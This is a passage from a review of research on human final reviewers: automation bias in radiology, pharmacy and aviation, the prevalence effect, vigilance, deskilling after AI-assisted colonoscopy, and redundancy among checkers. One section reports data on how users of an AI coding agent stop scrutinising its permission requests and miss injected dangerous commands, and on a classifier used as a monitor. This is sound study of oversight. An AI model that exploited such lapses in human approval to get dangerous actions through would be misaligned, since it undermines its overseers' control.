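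On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students chose the more reliable source. Another 69 students, who imagined a car whose computer and gauges gave conflicting readings, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator made commission errors because they did not check, not because they discounted what the gauges showed.

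The scenarios support that conclusion when the evidence is clear and easy to compare. But the students had no joystick to operate and no time pressure, and they knew both reliability figures, which reviewers rarely do. A gauge reading is also much less open to interpretation than a faint shadow on an X-ray.

Experiments with airline pilots make the distinction between checking the evidence and not checking it less clear. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they later wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to remember seeing expected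 signs that had not been there. If final reviewers do the same, asking them afterwards whether they checked the evidence will not reliably show whether they did.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

The simulator used easy events, which kept shared difficulty out of the comparison. In breast screening, readers and software often struggle with the same cancers, so researchers must separate the effect of shared difficulty from the effect of the software's advice. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, set out to measure how often readers miss a cancer that the software has missed (the readers' conditional miss rate).

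Twenty professional readers examined mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, with the software's output on a printed copy. The researchers had chosen cases on which the software did badly. Of the 30 cancers, it had marked the right place in only 10, other places in 11, and nothing in 9.

The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, far fewer than the researchers expected. The researchers therefore recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without the software.

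| Share of correct decisions | With the software's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers who did not see the software's output missed 54% of the cancers it had left unmarked, so these cancers were hard for people too. Readers who saw the output missed 79%. If the two groups were equally able and cautious, the additional 25 percentage points came from the output changing readers' judgement. Six experienced readers later helped the researchers identify six cancers that were probably invisible on the films. With those cancers excluded, readers missed 67% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 46% without it, which is still a large difference.

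The main doubt is whether the groups were comparable. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers in the first group were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the second. The first group also recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. A group that was more reluctant to recall anyone would show part of this pattern, and its reluctance would matter most for borderline cancers.

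A later study avoided the problem by having the same ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI. Sánchez (2026) describes it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. On cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and again included many more AI errors than usual, but the result makes it harder to attribute Alberdi and colleagues' finding to a difference between groups.

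The readers in the 2004 study also had a fairly good reason to relax. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked cases from healthy women. An unmarked case therefore had at most a one-in-four chance of being a cancer. In the new set the chance was one in three. Nobody told the readers about the change, and some did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting, when in fact fewer of them pointed to a cancer.

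### How the judgement changes

The simplest mechanism is that people search less. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching a film too early because the software had put no marks on it. The software put about two marks on the average case, most of them false alarms, so a film with none stood out as probably normal.

Readers may also have noticed an abnormality, such as a faint cluster of specks, and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. If so, they were using the absence of a mark as a diagnosis, although the manufacturer meant the marks to draw attention to places a reader might overlook. This explanation is more plausible because readers were supposed to study each film before looking at the software's output. If they did, the output could not have shortened their first search, but it could still have changed their minds.

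Marks can also draw attention to the wrong place. In the eye-tracking study, readers changed where they looked only when the AI's marks were wrong. Alberdi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since readers found fewer cancers when the marks were elsewhere on the film. But recall decisions alone cannot show whether a reader looked in the wrong place or saw a shadow and explained it away, because the patient is not recalled in either case.

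Experience with the machine can strengthen all of these tendencies. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people divide their attention, especially when other tasks compete for it. When someone skips a check because the machine is usually right, usually nothing bad happens, and the next check becomes easier to skip. They also argued that people may look at contrary evidence without taking it in, which would explain how a pilot could glance at the right instruments and still act on a false alarm.

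Skitka and her colleagues also proposed two social mechanisms. People make less effort in groups than alone, and they may treat a computer they work with as another member of the team. They may also defer to the computer as an authority. In the simulator, participants who off-loaded more responsibility made more errors, which fits the first mechanism but is only a correlation.

In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. This result counts against the idea that machines have a special authority, and much of what people call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. The experiment does not distinguish deferring to expertise from anchoring on the suggested answer, because both labels named a source that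 deserved some respect. To separate the two, a researcher would need to attribute the advice to someone like the student in the prescription example.

### When the machine proposes an answer

Some systems propose a verdict rather than only marking where to look on an X-ray, which makes commission errors easier to study. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

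| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, and experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that measured its radiologists mostly on cases where the AI was right could easily conclude that its beginners were as good as its specialists.

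The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists compares their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong with their accuracy when it was right. The right suggestions presumably raised the higher figure, so the fall does not measure how much harm the wrong ones did. To measure that, researchers would have to know how often the same radiologists were correct without any suggestion.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Wrong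 advice therefore leads some people to abandon answers that they would otherwise have got right.

The study of 457 clinicians also tested a popular safeguard by giving some of them image-based explanations, which are meant to show what the model relied on so that doctors can spot poor reasoning. The explanations did not significantly protect them from the wrong advice. They may still have a small benefit, but Sánchez gives a reason not to expect a large one. Such explanations are usually approximations, produced by a second method after the model has made its prediction. They can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to tell whether it is correct.

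Machine errors were unusually common in all these experiments. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and the software in Alberdi and colleagues' study missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the earlier trial. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many patients automation bias harms, but they may not exaggerate the effect of each error. People who see a machine fail repeatedly may become suspicious of it, whereas in ordinary use an error usually follows a run of many more than ten correct answers.

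The lack of consequences could also affect the results in either direction. A radiologist might take less care with a test film because no patient will suffer, or more care because researchers are watching. The experiments do show that wrong advice can change the decisions of trained professionals.

People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both mistakes. A reviewer who always overruled the software would make no commission errors but would also reject all its correct advice, so a low rate of agreement is not a sign of good judgement.

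### Advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis, a treatment plan and reasons for both in confident prose. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this makes overreliance more likely, because people tend to mistake fluency for accuracy. A model's false statements can also have the same tone as its true ones, and its answers often agree with what the user already thinks. That agreement is especially misleading for a final reviewer. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis and gets the same one from the model may count it as a second opinion, although the model may only have repeated the doctor's own.

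The effort of checking also changes. A reader can inspect a marked spot on an X-ray in seconds, but Sánchez points out that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. But difficulty cannot be the only reason they defer. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, even though the lawyers could have looked up each one.

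Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which forty-four physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they chose. For half the physicians, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result does not depend on how often a particular model makes mistakes. A better model would make fewer errors, but the trial provides no reason to think physicians would catch more of the errors that remained.

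Written cases give the doctor all the facts at the start, but in a real consultation the doctor has to decide what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, tested a system that made suggestions while physicians were still collecting information. It too found signs of overreliance. Early advice could do harm that a written case would not reveal, because a doctor who accepts a diagnosis too soon may never ask the question that would have ruled it out.

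The best evidence from real patients comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%). In 67 of those 115, the recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. Treating the clinicians as final reviewers of the model's advice gives a miss rate of 58%.

That figure does not measure automation bias, because some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the recommendation, and the records had no comparison group to show what they would have done alone. The model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Still, the clinic data address one objection to the laboratory studies, since these clinicians were treating real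 patients and harmful advice was fairly uncommon, yet more than half of it reached the notes.

### Whether expertise protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Other small studies have found that experience gives stronger protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI findings of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

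Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found an even larger advantage for more advanced trainees, whose odds of being swayed were about one-eleventh those of less advanced trainees. That study used written descriptions instead of images, and its sample was far too small to give a reliable estimate of the advantage's size.

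Povyakalo and colleagues found almost the reverse when they reanalysed data from professionals who read the same mammograms with and without software. They ranked readers by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy cases without the software, measured as the share of cancers a reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. They also ranked the cancers by how many readers missed them.

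| Readers | Cancers | Change in detection rate with the software |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 weaker readers | 45 easier ones | Up 1.6 percentage points |
| The 6 best readers | 15 harder ones | Down 14.5 percentage points |

With the machine's advice, each of the best readers missed about two more of the 15 hard cancers, while a weaker reader detected less than one extra cancer among the 45 easier ones. These opposite changes help explain why the original trial found no significant effect on average.

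Six readers are a small group, and Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries between groups after looking at the results. Luck could also have affected the results, because people who score best on one test partly through luck tend to do less well on the next. The researchers think this had little influence, since a reader's overall ranking was only weakly related to how many cancers the reader detected without the software. Their argument is reasonable but does not rule the effect out.

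The type of error may explain why expertise helped in some studies and not in this one. A false AI finding on a brain scan, like the false alarms in Liu and Gao's study of AI code reviewers, gives an expert something to check, but a missing mark does not. The best readers also find hard-to-detect cancers from faint signs, which are the easiest to dismiss. If this is right, experience protects better against commission errors than against omission errors. But the studies of people used different tasks and different definitions of expertise, so only an experiment that gives the same experts both kinds of error could settle the question.

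### Whether training and accountability protect

Skitka tested training in a second simulator experiment with 144 students. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another was told they had to. A third group also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
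| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training, but students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did having a second student help watch the display.

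None of these measures reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction, such as to press a button, can remind people of their training and lead them to ask whether the instruction is right. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them, so they have to watch the gauges constantly.

All 44 physicians in the language-model trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but the wrong advice still harmed their reasoning. Because the trial included no physicians without this training, it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

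The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots more accountable for how they handled the automation had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

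In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors than students who did not. Accountability may have helped students more than pilots because it gave them a new reason to look, since a student in a laboratory normally answers to nobody for a missed gauge. An airline pilot already answers for the lives of everyone on board, and an experimenter can add very little to that. Most final reviewers, such as a hospital pharmacist whose signature releases a drug, are closer to the pilot's position.

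## Rare errors, heavy volume and lost practice

Hiding an earlier check's verdict from the final reviewer stops her from relying on it, but the check still changes the work that reaches her. In the hospital where software cuts the share of wrong prescriptions from 5% to about 0.5%, a pharmacist who reviews 200 prescriptions a day meets about one error a day instead of ten, and that one is probably hard to spot. This can affect her even if she has never heard of the software. She gets used to approving prescriptions, her work becomes more monotonous, and she gets less practice at catching errors.

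### Missing what is rarely there

The *prevalence effect* is the rise in a searcher's miss rate when the targets become rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave the best-known demonstration in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

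Targets in real searches are often even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons for missing an error. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong items from correct ones. The *decision threshold* is how suspicious an item must look before the person stops it. Suppose the pharmacist's degree of suspicion averages 0 for correct prescriptions and 2.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Her sensitivity, d, is 2.5. If she raises her threshold, she stops fewer correct prescriptions but misses more wrong ones.

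The best threshold depends on p, the share of items that are wrong, and k, how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

threshold = d/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d

When half of all prescriptions are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.25, at which she misses 11% of the errors. As errors become rarer, the best threshold rises. The table shows the results at three thresholds when 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are wrong.

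| Threshold | Errors missed, of 100 | Correct prescriptions stopped, of 9,900 | Best threshold if a miss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 | 1,046 | 99 times worse than a false alarm |
| 2.00 | 31 | 225 | 15 times worse |
| 3.09 | 72 | 10 | Equally bad |

A pharmacist who wanted only to minimise mistakes should therefore let 72 of the 100 errors through. She would make 82 mistakes in total, rather than the 1,057 she would make with a threshold of 1.25. Her sensitivity is the same in every row, so a higher miss rate does not necessarily mean that she is lazy or has lost ability. But a hospital that considers an overdose far worse than an unnecessary phone call to a doctor needs her to use a lower threshold than her daily experience encourages.

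Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found good support for this account in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with rare targets (in 1–30% of trials) and one with targets in about half of trials. On average, rarity raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The threshold rose more when the difference in prevalence was larger.

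The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which often means that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

A change of threshold may not fully explain the effect either. A leading model adds a *quitting threshold*, the time a person spends searching before deciding that nothing is there. A pharmacist who hardly ever finds a problem in the kidney tests may stop opening them, and so miss a bad result. A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports four experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare but did not raise fewer false alarms. False alarms were already uncommon, which would have made a fall harder to detect, but the researchers doubted that this fully explained the result.

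### Professionals, and experiments that found no effect

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent the prevalence effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how specialists read the same breast X-rays in ordinary clinical work and in a session where cancers were common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a busy clinic differs from a test session in other ways, such as interruptions. But Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in airport security staff.

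Some kinds of error are extremely rare even when errors in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Thirty of the 78 items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference. A hospital pharmacist would likewise seldom see an unusual error, such as a dose based on another patient's weight, and would have few chances to learn to recognise it.

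Some experiments have found little or no prevalence effect. Where the effect does appear, one possible reason is that people in a laboratory fall into a rhythm, so someone who has pressed the "absent" key fifty times in a row may press it again just as the target comes into view. Participants who were allowed to correct their previous answer caught many of these mistakes. This explanation is less convincing for radiologists, who don't report on X-rays by pressing one of two keys every few seconds.

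Feedback also affects the threshold shift. In many experiments, a message after each trial tells people whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback increased the shift by about one standard deviation. They also describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. Without feedback, a pharmacist who rarely saw a dangerous dose might likewise start querying doses she used to accept.

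Most final reviewers get little immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate their problem. But the specialists in the clinic probably didn't get immediate feedback either, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. This also increased false alarms, as would be expected if the bursts lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from other things.

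### Attention during a long watch

Rare events also make it hard to keep paying attention. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. This fall in detection over time is called the *vigilance decrement*.

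Psychologists still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Some think that monotony makes people less alert or lets their minds wander. In a 2008 paper, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued instead that watching for rare events is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention. People who see fewer signals than they expected may also gradually require more evidence before they report one, in which case some of the decrement is a slow version of the prevalence effect.

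The explanations suggest different remedies. More varied work should help a bored watcher and rest should help an exhausted one, but neither would do much for someone who has correctly learned that signals are rare.

Mackworth's results apply most directly to people who monitor a live process. The double jump his observers watched for was over in a moment, whereas an X-ray or a prescription stays in view until the reviewer moves on, so someone whose attention lapses for a few seconds can still look again.

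### Alerts and approvals

*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention to warnings that follows a long run of unnecessary ones. It probably contributed to the UCSF overdose, in which a doctor overrode a correct warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that the problem is common, with doctors overriding between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

These figures do not show how many of the overrides were mistakes. Sánchez describes a system that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of the system's alerts were false, so a doctor who handled every alert perfectly would still have overridden about 88% of them. The system also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, so following all its alerts would not have made patients safe.

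AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, create a similar problem when they ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes *approval fatigue*, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Earlier in 2026, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's data, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

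An approval rate depends on what people are reviewing as well as how well they review it, so a high rate does not prove poor review. If 3% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses 3% of commands at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they do not approve everything. But a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wanted, so users would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read every command carefully.

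To measure how well people review commands, a researcher has to know which ones are dangerous. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

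| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so their conditional miss rate was 95%, compared with an ordinary miss rate of 86%. If testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and behaved in the same way, the two together would have missed 110 dangerous commands, only 6 fewer than the classifier alone. Human review might have added even less in practice, because testers would have seen dangerous commands less often.

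The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like growing fatigue, but it could also be that people who approved requests quickly were more likely to reach 50.

Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own to protect, but the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, although not that the study was about permissions. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

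Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users therefore see fewer requests, but the ones they see are more likely to be difficult or important.

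### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents existed. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over control from human operators. She argued that designers often regarded operators as unreliable and tried to replace them, but left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator was then responsible for an arbitrary collection of hard tasks, often with little support.

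She thought that automation also made people worse at those tasks. Skilled operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, but this ability fades without use. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn which methods work by trying them. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had less practice and no such preparation, and usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

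Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This somewhat overstates his results, since his volunteers still caught about three-quarters of the signals after the first half-hour. But she also thought the task "impossible" because an operator cannot reliably tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong if the company installed it to make better decisions than people. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean.

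Her argument implied that the early results of automation could be misleading, because the first people to monitor a new system had usually done the job by hand, and the system could depend on skills that the next generation would never acquire. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, having them practise on simulators. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

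Bainbridge supported her case with examples and earlier research, not a new experiment, and some of it fits final review better than the rest. A pharmacist needs to remember how kidney failure changes a dose, and she will have less practice at this if software catches most of the relevant errors. She doesn't, however, have to bring an unstable chemical process under control within minutes.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

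The best-known test of the loss-of-practice argument in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 Polish doctors at four centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. The centres introduced AI that marked possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from before and after its introduction.

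| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain it.

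If regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, trials in which the same doctors work with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. In the last two rows, AI seems to raise detection by about 3 points, but doctors had found more adenomas before it was introduced.

However, the study was observational, and other changes could have produced the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the roughly three months before AI to 1,382 in the roughly three months after. Doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The additional patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex did not capture.

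Another reason for caution is that the detection rate with AI was also lower than the original rate, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The drop was smaller with AI than without it, as one would expect if doctors had lost skill and the AI was making up for it. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered both rates. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

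Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively on a day without them, but could recover quickly if the AI were permanently removed.

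*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
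|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group became significantly worse or better after giving up AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may never have come to depend on it, which could explain why giving it up didn't make them significantly worse.

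The Norwegian study had weaknesses too. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and doctors may have improved over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the experienced doctors, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two studies also counted different growths. Together they give some reason to worry about doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but little evidence of lasting damage.

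Some doctors dispute that a fall in unaided detection would necessarily be a loss. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". With AI searching the picture, a doctor might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else, so it cannot show that their skills were reallocated. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors said the Polish study had produced hypotheses that still needed proper trials.

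Neither colonoscopy study tests Bainbridge's claim that automation leaves people with the hardest cases, because the doctors still examined whole bowels and saw obvious growths as well as faint ones. By contrast, a pharmacist who checks for errors after good software has done so sees few of the obvious errors from which she learned to recognise subtler ones, and a colleague who joins after the software is introduced may see hardly any.

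## Second checkers, sign-off and legal duties

An organisation that doubts its final reviewer can add a second one. Two pharmacists checking the same prescriptions will miss more errors than the product of their individual miss rates suggests, because some errors are hard for both to spot. Adding a colleague may also change how carefully each works.

### More people, less effort each

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure, which was actually a recording. They were less likely to get help before the seizure ended if they believed others had heard it too.

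| People who could help, as the student believed | Students who got help | Chance that at least one person would, if all behaved this way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column assumes that people decide separately. If they do, a real victim would have been no safer with five listeners than with one. A second pharmacist has a stronger reason to act than a bystander, because checking is her job. But she may still read faster if she knows a colleague will read the same prescription.

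The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could produce less security:

- Common-cause failures: for example, a new guard could be a traitor who lets the attackers past all the others.
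- Shirking: each guard relies on the others to stay alert.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take more risks.

The danger of traitors can outweigh the benefit of extra guards even if nobody shirks. Suppose a site has a 1% chance of an outside attack each year, and each guard independently misses 20% of attacks and has a 0.1% chance of secretly helping an attacker.

| Guards | Outside attack succeeds | A guard betrays the site | Total yearly risk |
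|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.31% |

On these invented figures, two guards are better than one, but three are slightly worse.

Few pharmacists commit sabotage, so shirking and overcompensation matter more for final review. The *Challenger* launch is an example of overcompensation. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. The manufacturer's written recommendation to launch noted that if the primary seal did not seat, the secondary seal would. But the secondary seal was also rubber and just as cold.

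Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause failures. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how much real guards shirk. Sagan also accepted that extra guards might bring a substantial benefit, so his argument is a reason to test a second checker before relying on it.

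### Double checks and second readings

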